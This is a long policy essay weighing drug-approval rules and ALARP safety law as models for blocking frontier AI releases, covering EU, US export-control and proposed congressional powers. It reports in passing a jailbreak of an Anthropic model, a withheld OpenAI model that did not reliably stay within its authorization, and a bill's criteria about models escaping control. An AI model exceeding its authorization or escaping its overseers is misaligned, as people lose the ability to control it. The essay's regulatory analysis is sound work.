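A blood thinner has one indication, while a frontier model may write software, answer medical questions and help plan a crime. The model's benefits in one use are hard to weigh against its risks in another, so critics of the analogy doubt that a regulator could make a single approval decision for the whole model.

The regulator could authorize the model for stated uses, as a medicine is authorized for stated diseases, rather than give a single verdict on it. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that the FDA already requires developers of gene editing, another technology with many uses, to specify its intended uses. But a user can ask an approved chatbot for something outside those uses. Off-label prescribing is common in medicine even though patients get the product through a doctor, and AI Now observes that AI has no mature equivalent of the doctors and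 insurers who provide a second line of defense.

Authorizing a model by level of access would be easier to enforce, because a developer can check who a customer is more easily than what the customer intends. Customers could still lie or share their access. A regulator might authorize a model for the developer's own researchers, for identified security firms under monitoring, for the general public or for publication of its weights, requiring stronger evidence at each step. This resembles the controlled access program for lecanemab. Authorizing by access therefore answers much of the objection for models that developers run themselves, but none of it once the weights are public.

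A patient who takes a risky drug also expects to benefit from it. With a frontier model, a company may gain from a service that exposes millions of non-users to the risk of a cyberattack or an epidemic. These people have not agreed to that risk, and a favorable average of benefits and harms would hide that some people bear the harm while others benefit.

A vaccine can harm people who never received it. The oral polio vaccine contains a weakened live virus, which a vaccinated child can pass on. That can protect other people, but in rare cases the virus regains its ability to paralyze. In its last decades of routine use in the United States, the vaccine caused around eight cases of paralysis a year, some in people who had only been in contact with a vaccinated child. In 2000, the country switched entirely to an injected vaccine that contains no live virus. Europe's new ground for refusing a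 medicine, environmental risk, also concerns people who may never take the medicine.

These cases show that a medicine regulator can consider harm to people who don't take the medicine, but they are a limited precedent. The contacts of vaccinated children belonged to a population that was also protected from polio. Infectious-disease specialists also knew the danger signs, as Carpenter and Ezell point out about transmissible risks from medicines. An AI regulator would have to weigh a benefit to some people against a poorly understood risk to others, and drug law offers little guidance on how to do so.

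### Rare catastrophes

Medicine regulators can sometimes address concern about a rare harm by requiring a larger trial. In 1999 the maker of RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, withdrew it after reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in roughly 1 in 10,000 vaccinated infants. The makers of the next two vaccines each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants. By the rule of thumb described earlier, if 30,000 vaccinated infants had no cases, a rate above 1 in 10,000 would be unlikely.

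The same method is hopeless for a catastrophe. Suppose people hold a billion sessions with a model each year, and society would accept at most one catastrophe in a thousand years. The chance per session must then be below 1 in a trillion. To support that figure by the rule of thumb, testers would need

3 × 1,000,000,000,000 = 3 trillion

sessions without a catastrophe, or 3,000 years of normal use. The sessions would also have to resemble real ones, including those of skilled criminals.

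Under medicine law, missing evidence counts against the applicant, so an AI regulator following the same rule could refuse a model simply because nobody could tell whether it was safe. The case for putting the burden of proof on the applicant is stronger when the harm can't be repaired. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article from October 2026, argues that insurance and compensation funds are based on the assumption that a company can pay for the damage, which is not true of an existential catastrophe.

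The burden of proof determines the outcome when the evidence is inconclusive. But if the regulator demands direct proof that a catastrophe is sufficiently rare, no developer can supply it, and the approval process becomes a ban. Drug regulators apply the burden less literally. They approve drugs whose rare side effects are still unknown, partly because those side effects injure one patient at a time and the regulator can intervene after the first cases.

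A workable rule would need an intermediate endpoint. The developer might have to show that the model cannot carry out an essential step in a dangerous task, even when skilled testers remove its safeguards and try hard to make it succeed. If it can, the developer would have to show that safeguards and access limits keep that ability from people who would misuse it. This would be a surrogate endpoint, and as Makena showed, such an endpoint may turn out not to predict the real outcome. But because the burden of proof is on the developer, a regulator would have good reason to refuse a model that fails such a test without waiting for a catastrophe.

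### Frequent updates and free rivals

Developers may change a model every month, while EMA takes many months to assess a single application. Requiring a full application for every update would leave users with old versions, including some with known security faults.

Medicine has quicker procedures for expected changes. For medical software, the Ada Lovelace Institute describes predetermined change control plans, in which the developer states in advance what it may change and how it will check the result. The FDA then allows those changes without a new approval, but a new use still needs one. Similarly, makers of influenza vaccines regularly change the virus strains without repeating the large trials that first supported the vaccine.

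A plan of this kind could cover a better filter or a correction to a model's tone, but not a large gain in ability, because the earlier tests would no longer apply. The regulator could require repeated tests of dangerous abilities and a new application if the scores exceeded a set level. That answers most of the objection about updates, provided the tests are quick and can detect the gain.

Refusing one company's model may do little good if another company releases a similar one. Within a single country, an approval gate addresses this problem because every company needs permission, so the rival's model has to pass the same tests. A drug refusal also binds only the applicant, but a second company with an unproven drug faces the same regulator.

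The difference from medicine is much greater across borders. European patients mostly do not take a drug that Europe has refused, even if the United States approves it, but an attacker in a country that allows a dangerous model can use it to harm people anywhere. Hassabis wants his standards to apply to every frontier model, wherever it was made, but TechCentral notes that he does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit theirs. One of those developers, Zhipu, holds that security comes from broad access.

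A regulator can deny foreign developers access to a large market, and other countries may copy its rules, as many copied the FDA's. A refusal may also give governments and companies time to fix weaknesses before a rival matches the model. The value of that time depends on how long the delay lasts and how people use it. Refusing a closed model achieves very little if an equally capable one is already available for download.

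### Would a gate cost lives?

Opponents of licensing argue that delay also harms people, because a model that speeds up medical research or improves diagnosis could save lives, and each month of review would postpone those benefits. The American investor Marc Andreessen wrote in a 2023 manifesto that deaths are a form of murder if an AI could have prevented them but someone stopped that AI from existing.

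The manifesto names medicine, car crashes and pandemics as areas where AI could save lives, but it does not estimate how many deaths a delay of a given length would cause. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom AI Now quotes, make a broader economic case that an "FDA for algorithms" would bring technological stagnation and threaten the United States' lead in the digital economy. The evidence for this is the past success of lightly regulated software, most of which could not have caused a catastrophe.

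The drug-lag studies are better evidence that an approval system can delay useful products, but they measured drugs that later trials had shown to be beneficial. The largest claimed benefits of AI are forecasts. Amodei suggested in 2024 that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He now wants an approval gate, so someone can believe in very large benefits without opposing one.

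A rough calculation shows what the argument needs. About 60 million people die worldwide each year. Suppose a new model would prevent 0.1 percent of those deaths, compared with the models people already have. A 30-day delay would then cost

60,000,000 × 0.001 × 30/365 ≈ 4,900 lives.

If the review guards against a catastrophe that would kill a million people, it is worth the delay when it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by more than about half a percentage point. A year-long review would result in 60,000 deaths, so it would have to lower the chance by 6 points.

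Both of the important figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of either. The calculation still shows why the comparator matters, because a month's delay loses only what the new model would have added to existing ones during that month, not everything that AI does for medicine. It also shows that the objection becomes much more serious if an AI regulator takes as long as a medicine regulator. A developer that wanted to rely on this objection could supply evidence of the lives its model would save, and a medicine-style gate would be the first rule to require such evidence.

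## Who can block a frontier model today, and by what test?

Neither the European Union nor the United States requires a developer to get approval before releasing a frontier model. The European Commission can have a model withdrawn, and in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control law to take two models out of use. Several American bills would create a clearer power to block models. Almost all of these rules depend on how dangerous a model is and leave out its benefits. The main exception is an auditing standard in a House bill, which compares a model's benefits with its catastrophic risk.

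### The European Commission

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission may "request" that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* gives the text as of 27 July 2026. Although the Act calls this a request, a provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

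The only condition the article states for withdrawal is that it be "necessary and appropriate". For the milder measure of requiring a provider to reduce a risk, the Commission must first have evaluated the model and have a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Read literally, the article would let the Commission have a model withdrawn because its maker had not supplied the required documents. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, supports this reading, since it lists withdrawal and recall among the ways to enforce the Act's obligations. Medicine authorities can also act against a product because its documents are incorrect.

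A withdrawal on safety grounds would probably rest on systemic risk, which the Act defines without mentioning benefits. The definition covers risks that come from the most capable general-purpose models, can spread widely and have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

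A provider could still cite its model's benefits to contest the Commission's measures, because EU law requires them to be proportionate. If a new filter would remove most of the danger, a court might find that withdrawing a widely used model went too far. But unlike a drug company, the provider would never have to prove that its product was useful.

The Commission must justify its request, and the preamble gives providers procedural rights taken from EU product-safety law, including the right to be heard. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may first open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers safeguards against a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

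### The export-control order of June 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was open to the public and had safeguards against misuse, while Claude Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed and went to fewer customers. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that a researcher at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak) that might help attackers break into computer systems. Amazon's chief executive told the government about it.

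On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order included foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone instead of trying to sort its customers by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

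The government did not publish the order, but Bloomberg obtained it and published it four days later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* analyzes its legal basis. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, in confidence, that it now needs a license for a particular export. The department relied on two provisions:

- Section 744.22 of the export regulations concerns military intelligence in a set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela. HEAL Security gives its test as an "unacceptable risk" that an item will go to a military-intelligence use or user.
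- Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the United States Code allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

The legal test was therefore danger, specifically from foreign military intelligence. That test fits the reported facts badly. A jailbreak that helps criminals attack computers is a different problem from foreign military intelligence. The order also covered the citizens of every foreign country, and Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

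Neither provision requires the government to consider what users would lose. When the government decides which technologies count as emerging, the statute does require it to consider how controls would affect their development in the United States. That requirement protects American industry, but it doesn't make the government judge whether a product's benefits outweigh its risks.

The order also shifted the burden of proof to Anthropic. Commerce did not have to prove its case to anyone before the order took effect, and Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence. For the weeks the order was in force, Anthropic needed a license to serve foreign users and so had to satisfy the department, much as a drug company without an authorization has to satisfy a regulator.

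### Was it legal?

If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States, export law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. Commerce's order assumed that letting someone use a model counts as such a release.

Harvard Law Review finds this a considerable stretch. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. The department itself wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology does not amount to releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

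Commerce could reply that users can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But engineers can also, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, and the regulations still exclude that version from the rule on transfers to foreigners.

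Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was less skeptical and called the legal authority plausible, though he wrote before the letter became public. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce regularly sends such letters to chip companies about particular buyers in China. The breadth of this order was new. A customer sued on June 23, and Commerce lifted the order a week later.

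Anthropic objected to the standard as well as the procedure. It said the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The comparison with other models is a sound argument if the facts are as Anthropic describes them, but Anthropic is the company under investigation, and the government has not published its own evidence.

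The company added that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so a rule that removed a model for one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. Reddie also thinks perfect resistance is unattainable. Medicine regulators can accept imperfect safeguards when the benefits are large enough, but the export rules have no provision for weighing benefits.

### How the order ended

On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to a list of trusted American organizations, after determining that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In return, according to Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*, Anthropic agreed to find and address security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards for future releases.

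Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. No law required that approval. The export controls resembled a British prohibition notice more than a medicine refusal, because they took effect at once and ended when the authority was satisfied with the precautions.

The government also asked OpenAI, without issuing an order, to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed and at first gave the model only to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". An informal request has no stated legal test and leaves a developer with no decision to challenge in court.

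### The White House and licensing

Three weeks before the order against Anthropic, President Donald Trump refused to sign a much weaker measure. In early May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had gone on television and compared the administration's plans to FDA approval. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) describes the leaked draft of an executive order that followed. It would have given the government access to certain frontier models for 90 days before launch, but only if their developers agreed. One clause stated that the order did not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

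Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but postponed the signing that day, saying the order could have been "a blocker" and that he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. The Washington Post reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks had each spoken to him in the preceding hours.

The order he later signed, Executive Order 14409, also excludes mandatory licensing. In July Sriram Krishnan, the outgoing White House AI adviser, again ruled out an "FDA for AI". In August the administration finalized a voluntary framework for testing models, but it had not published the framework by September 10, CBS News reported. Later in September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord, also voluntary, that relies on internal and external auditors.

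Görgen thinks the comparison with the FDA was wrong from the start, because the draft would have had an intelligence service, the National Security Agency, test models in secret. The FDA works under a public statute, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. Secrecy is easier to defend when a test result could show attackers how to use a model. But it would prevent outsiders from checking whether the government held every developer to the same standard, and one suspicion about the order against Anthropic was that it had not.

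### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed power to block a frontier model is in a US House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), written by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The bill was introduced on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It would therefore cover the period before release, when a medicine-style gate offers little protection. The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that such a model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident:

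- death or serious injury to more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property

The model must also have done at least one of three things. It may have given help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. Without meaningful human oversight, it may have carried out a cyberattack or done something that would be a crime, such as murder or theft, if a person did it. Or it may have escaped the control of its developer or user.

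The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this requires the risk to be present or impending, but not the disaster itself, so the Secretary could suspend a model today over a foreseeable attack several years away. A court might instead give "imminent" its ordinary meaning and require the harm to be close.

The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent for that, the order could come first. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at the latest. A final order, which requires a written finding, would last 90 days, so the two together could stop a model for

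45 + 90 = 135 days

before the Secretary had to make a new finding. There is no limit on the number of renewals, but each must rest on the facts at that time.

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The developer could not go to court until the order was final, except to bring constitutional claims. The court could then overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. These terms favor the government in an emergency, but doubt alone would not be enough to block a model, though it can be enough to keep a new medicine off the market.

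An order could apply to particular users, purposes or means of access. It would have to describe any correction that could remove the danger, but the Secretary could issue the order even if such a correction existed. It would also cover fine-tuned versions of the suspended model and later models trained largely on its output, which addresses part of Carpenter and Ezell's worry about altered versions. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone knowingly acting with them, so it could not recall weights that other people had already downloaded.

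Anthropic's defense of Fable would be harder to make under this bill. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find outside a foundation model, the bill's term for a general-purpose model. Showing that GPT-5.5 could provide the same information would therefore not be enough. A developer might still argue that help from a publicly available rival model is itself "publicly available", since the weapons part of the definition does not count such help.

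### A benefit test for auditors

The same bill contains something close to the medicine test. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a private, government-licensed verification organization to assess whether it achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. An earlier draft from June, the US House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), contained nearly the same definition.

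This standard is weaker than the medicine test in two ways. The benefits only have to be anticipated, so a developer could rely on forecasts where a drug company would need trial results. And only catastrophic risk counts against the model, so a verifier could ignore widespread fraud or many small accidents, as long as no single incident was bad enough to count as catastrophic.

Failing the standard would not by itself take a model out of use. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the model to the Secretary within 72 hours. The summary describes no such referral for a model whose benefits merely fail to outweigh its risk.

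The two standards can also conflict in the opposite direction. Suppose a model is expected to save 100,000 lives through better medicine, and has a 1 percent chance of causing an epidemic that kills a million people. The expected loss is

0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 lives.

If only lives count, the 100,000 lives the model would save are ten times the 10,000 deaths expected from it, so it meets the auditors' standard. But a 1 percent chance of a million deaths is surely a material risk of more than 50 deaths, so the Secretary could suspend the same model. The Secretary "may" issue an order but does not have to, and so can consider the 100,000 lives, though section 8 does not require it.

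### The other bills

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which summarizes a September Reuters report. Developers could challenge the decision in federal court. They would also have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have. The duty of care sounds like British safety law, but without a text nobody can tell whether it would require precautions up to the point of gross disproportion.

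A 2025 US Senate bill, S. 2938, comes closer to requiring approval before deployment. It would bar anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without complying with an evaluation program run by the Department of Energy, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. But compliance means taking part and supplying information, so a developer could comply even if its system did badly in the evaluation.

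In October Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own draft bill. The bill's thresholds, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, match those of the FRONTIER Act, and The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that they resemble those in SB 53, an existing California law. But the bill has a shorter list of dangers. It covers only risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks and models evading their developer's controls, so help with a nerve agent would apparently not count.

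The draft also gives the final decision to a judge. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court in Washington to suspend the model, and no other department or official could do so. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, Commerce acts first and the court reviews later.

Requiring a judge's order protects developers against the kind of treatment Anthropic received in June, but it could delay a block by days in a real emergency. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic would be subject to the bill, which is a reason to look carefully at the bill's high thresholds. The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

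The FRONTIER Act might not have prevented the June order. The Act would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but the government could argue that it was acting on another ground, such as foreign military intelligence, and continue to use export controls.

Some proposals start from prohibition. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would require authorization, which puts the burden on the developer, as medicine law does. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called in October for drug-style approval of AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). A permanent ban is harsher than refusing a medicine, because a company whose medicine is refused can return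 with better evidence.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte. The new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, and would leave stricter state laws in place. Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

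AP reported on December 4 that Congress had no consensus on what a final law should contain. The new majorities, at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, are too small to override a presidential veto without Republican votes. Trump has opposed most measures that might slow the industry, so a law creating a power to block frontier models probably needs either his consent or substantial Republican support.

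### What the companies decided for themselves

Developers have also withheld models without being ordered to. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations, mainly so they could find and fix weaknesses in important software before attackers found them. It said general release of models this capable would have to wait for safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

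When Anthropic defended the public release of Fable 5 in June, it gave a more precise standard. Its safeguards, it said, made Fable's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry". This is a sensible test of how much danger one more release adds. But it takes for granted that the existing risk is acceptable, and small increases can accumulate. If each new model were 10 percent riskier than the last and everyone called that comparable, the tenth would be

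1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

times as risky as the model that came before the first.

OpenAI withheld a model for a different reason. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do. Limiting access to trusted customers, as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview, would not solve that problem, because the model could exceed its authorization even when working for an honest customer.

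Neither company's stated standard compares the model's benefits with its risks. Both companies presumably considered the benefits to customers and the downsides of a delay, but neither had to publish that judgement or convince anyone else of it.

### Danger thresholds and benefits

| Power or decision | Who decides | Stage | Who bears the burden of proof | Are benefits weighed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
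| AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Mainly after release | The Commission | Not in the stated test, but a provider can argue proportionality |
| Export-control order, June 2026 | Commerce Department | After release | In effect Anthropic, once it needed a license | No |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | Secretary of Commerce | Development, internal use or release | The Secretary | Not required |
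| FRONTIER Act, audit | Licensed private verifier | Continuous | The definition does not assign it | Yes, against catastrophic risk |
| Senate draft | The government, with court review | Release | Not yet known | Not yet known |
| S. 2938 | Department of Energy runs the evaluation | Before release | The developer must take part | Not in the rule on deployment |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Release or use | Apparently Commerce | Not in the reported terms |
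| Companies' own decisions | The developer | Before release | Nobody outside the company is involved | Not in the stated standards |

The powers in force and most of the bills set a danger threshold. None requires a developer to prove that its model is useful, so a useless model could stay on sale as long as it fell below the threshold. The Senate draft could still change.

The nearest equivalent in medicine is the US government's power to suspend an approved drug that presents an "imminent hazard", which it used against phenformin. But phenformin had already passed a review of its benefits and risks, and the emergency power was meant for cases where that review had failed. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft provide a similar emergency power without requiring models to be approved first.

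Lawmakers can still weigh benefits when they set a threshold, but they do so in advance and for all models at once. By allowing risks below 50 casualties or $1 billion, they would accept that useful technology causes some harm. Officials could then act quickly, without estimating how many lives a model might save over the next decade. The drawback is that a model that cures diseases gets the same allowance as one that writes advertisements.

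HSE sets a similar limit of 1 in 5,000 a year, for a single site, on the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people. The FRONTIER Act sets its threshold at almost the same number of casualties, counting serious injuries as well as deaths, but gives no probability. An engineer can estimate how often a refinery might explode and compare the result with HSE's figure. Under the Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have to decide whether a risk was "foreseeable and material", and two Secretaries with the same evidence could reach opposite conclusions.

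## Would the two tests reach different verdicts on the same model?

They could, and ALARP can be the stricter test. In the invented case below, a regulator that weighs benefits and risks evenly refuses a model if its yearly chance of causing a disaster is above 1 in 100. Under ALARP, the developer has to withhold the model if that chance is above 1 in 1,000, provided withholding counts as a safety measure. But if the law takes the release as given, ALARP never requires withholding.

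### One model, two calculations

All the numbers in this case are assumptions. A developer has trained a model and added the usual safeguards. Releasing it would bring £20 billion of benefit a year on top of what people get from existing models. Each year there would also be a probability p that the model causes a disaster killing one million people. If each death counts as a loss of £2 million, the disaster would cost

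1,000,000 × £2 million = £2 trillion.

The value per death is close to the official British figure. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost of a fatal workplace injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices, and using that number would lower the thresholds below by about 12 percent. But it comes from accidents that leave the rest of society working normally. A disaster with a million deaths would also disrupt hospitals, trade and government, so £2 trillion is probably too low.

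A regulator that counts a pound of harm the same as a pound of benefit refuses the model when

p × £2 trillion > £20 billion, or p > 1 in 100.

This is the weighted balance from the blood thinner example, with money as the common scale. Medicine regulators don't calculate in money, so it is only a simplified version of their test.

In the ALARP formula, withholding is a measure that costs £20 billion a year and removes the whole risk. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer may release the model only if

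£20 billion > 10 × p × £2 trillion, or p < 1 in 1,000.

| Yearly probability of disaster | Expected deaths a year | Expected loss a year | Even-handed balance | ALARP, if withholding counts as a measure | ALARP, if the release is taken as given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | £0.2 billion | Release | Release | Release |
| 1 in 2,000 | 500 | £1 billion | Release | Release | Release |
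| 1 in 500 | 2,000 | £4 billion | Release | Withhold | Release |
| 1 in 200 | 5,000 | £10 billion | Release | Withhold | Release |
| 1 in 50 | 20,000 | £40 billion | Refuse | Withhold | Release |

The two tests disagree when the risk is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. In that range the model does more good than harm on average, but ALARP gives the harm ten times the weight. ALARP seems lenient because it is normally applied without considering the option of withholding something entirely. When that option is included, ALARP favors safety much more than an even balance does.

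That bias makes sense for a relief valve, where too much caution makes a company somewhat poorer. It is harder to defend if the benefit is also measured in lives. At £2 million per life, £20 billion is equivalent to 10,000 lives. If the model saved that many people a year through better medicine, then at a probability of 1 in 500, applying ALARP would mean forgoing 10,000 lives saved a year to prevent an expected 2,000 deaths.

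The factor of 10 is open to argument. HSE's rules of thumb, which date from its evidence to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, are factors of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. A factor of 2 would move the ALARP threshold to 1 in 200. Legal guidance quoted in HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* supports a high factor here, because inspectors following it should take account of many people dying at once. Any factor above 1 makes ALARP stricter than the even-handed balance.

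ALARP would be stricter still if a court counted only the developer's own costs, as HSE does. If the developer would earn £5 billion of the £20 billion, it would have to withhold the model at any risk above 1 in 4,000, because the £15 billion that users would lose would not count.

If the law takes the release as given, the developer only has to answer for missing safeguards. In guidance for major chemical sites, since withdrawn, HSE asked operators what more they could do and why they had not done it. HSE did not count shutting the plant down completely among those further measures. If a new filter for the model halved a risk of 1 in 500, it would prevent an expected loss of £2 billion a year, and the developer might have to spend up to £20 billion a year on it. A developer earning £5 billion could not afford that and would have to stop. But if no further safeguard existed, this duty would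 not prevent release even if the risk were 1 in 2.

### When nobody knows the probability

Now suppose that p could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. The expected loss is then between £20 million and £200 billion a year, which is between a thousandth of the benefit and ten times the benefit.

A regulator could still try to take an average. Suppose that p is equally likely to fall in each tenfold step of the range, so that it has a one in four chance of lying between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. At the middle of the range, 1 in 1,000, the balance clearly favors release. But the high values raise the average to about 1 in 92, which makes the expected loss £21.7 billion, and the model narrowly fails. If the top of the range were 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 10, the expected loss would be £11.7 billion and the model would pass, so the verdict depends on the most pessimistic estimate that the regulator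 takes seriously.

The medicine rule on burden of proof avoids this averaging. The developer has to show that the benefits outweigh the risks, which here means that p is below 1 in 100. On the assumption above, there is a 75 percent chance that it is. A regulator that wanted confidence close to what it expects from a drug trial would refuse the model. The developer could not reach that confidence just by waiting, because by the rule of thumb for side effects that nobody has yet seen, that would take 300 years without a disaster. The developer would need indirect evidence, such as the tests of dangerous abilities described earlier.

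The developer would also have to prove the £20 billion benefit. If that figure were only a forecast, a medicine regulator could refuse the model because the benefit was unproven, even if p were zero.

ALARP puts a different burden on the developer. If the developer is prosecuted and withholding counts as a measure, it has to prove that withholding was not reasonably practicable, which means showing that p was more likely than not below 1 in 1,000. Half of the assumed range lies below 1 in 1,000, so the chance is exactly 50 percent and the developer narrowly fails. ALARP combines a stricter threshold with an easier standard of proof, and in this case both tests end in withholding.

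A court would not reason this neatly, and HSE would want more than an average. When a firm uses a calculation to reject a safety measure, HSE expects it to vary the uncertain inputs and check whether the answer changes. At the pessimistic end of the range, withholding costs £20 billion and prevents an expected loss of £200 billion, so no factor could make the cost disproportionate.

HSE also has a policy for when the science is too uncertain for an ordinary risk assessment. If there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if it is unlikely, officials construct credible scenarios and base regulation on them. The less they know about the likelihood, the more they focus on the consequences, and in the extreme case they assume the event will happen. For the model, that would mean weighing the full £2 trillion against £20 billion, so no developer could pass.

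However, the developer could dispute the "good reason". HSE looks for a resemblance to activities already known to be dangerous, or for a sound theoretical explanation of how the harm would occur. It does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence of safety, though it accepts that a thorough search that keeps finding nothing may be some evidence of safety.

The largest practical difference is that the medicine rule applies before release, while an ALARP prosecution after a million deaths would be of little use. If the release is taken as given, the uncertainty never counts against it and only strengthens the case for each additional safeguard.

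### A limit that ignores the benefits

HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 or more people at one industrial site, 1 in 5,000 a year, works differently from both calculations, because the benefits play no part in it. HSE has not published a version for a million deaths, but the limit can be extended with the formula

F(N) = (1 ÷ 5,000) × (50 ÷ N)ˢ

F(N) is the highest tolerable yearly frequency of an accident that kills N or more people. The exponent s sets how quickly this limit falls as N rises. If s is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, so the limit is a line with a slope of −1 on a graph with logarithmic scales. HSE assumed this slope in its withdrawn guidance for chemical sites and considered it consistent with past accidents.

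| Slope assumed | Limit for one million deaths, per year |
|---|---|
| 0 (the limit never tightens) | 1 in 5,000 |
| −1 (HSE's assumption for chemical sites) | 1 in 100 million |
| −2 (strong aversion to large disasters) | 1 in 2 trillion |

With a slope of −1, the limit is 100,000 times lower than the ALARP threshold and a million times lower than the even-handed one. The expected loss at the limit is £20,000 a year, against a benefit of £20 billion. The uncertainty about p no longer affects the verdict, because even the most optimistic value, 1 in 100,000, is a thousand times the limit. Even with a slope of 0, the limit would require withholding at a lower p than either calculation would.

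This extension stretches HSE's figure a long way, from an accident with 50 deaths to one 20,000 times as large. The limit also applies to each site separately, so Britain could have a thousand sites at the limit and expect an accident with 50 or more deaths every five years. A model that serves a whole country resembles an entire industry more than one site, so it might deserve a looser limit. However, a model could cause harm across the whole country at once, while a thousand chemical plants cannot all explode together, which counts against loosening the limit.

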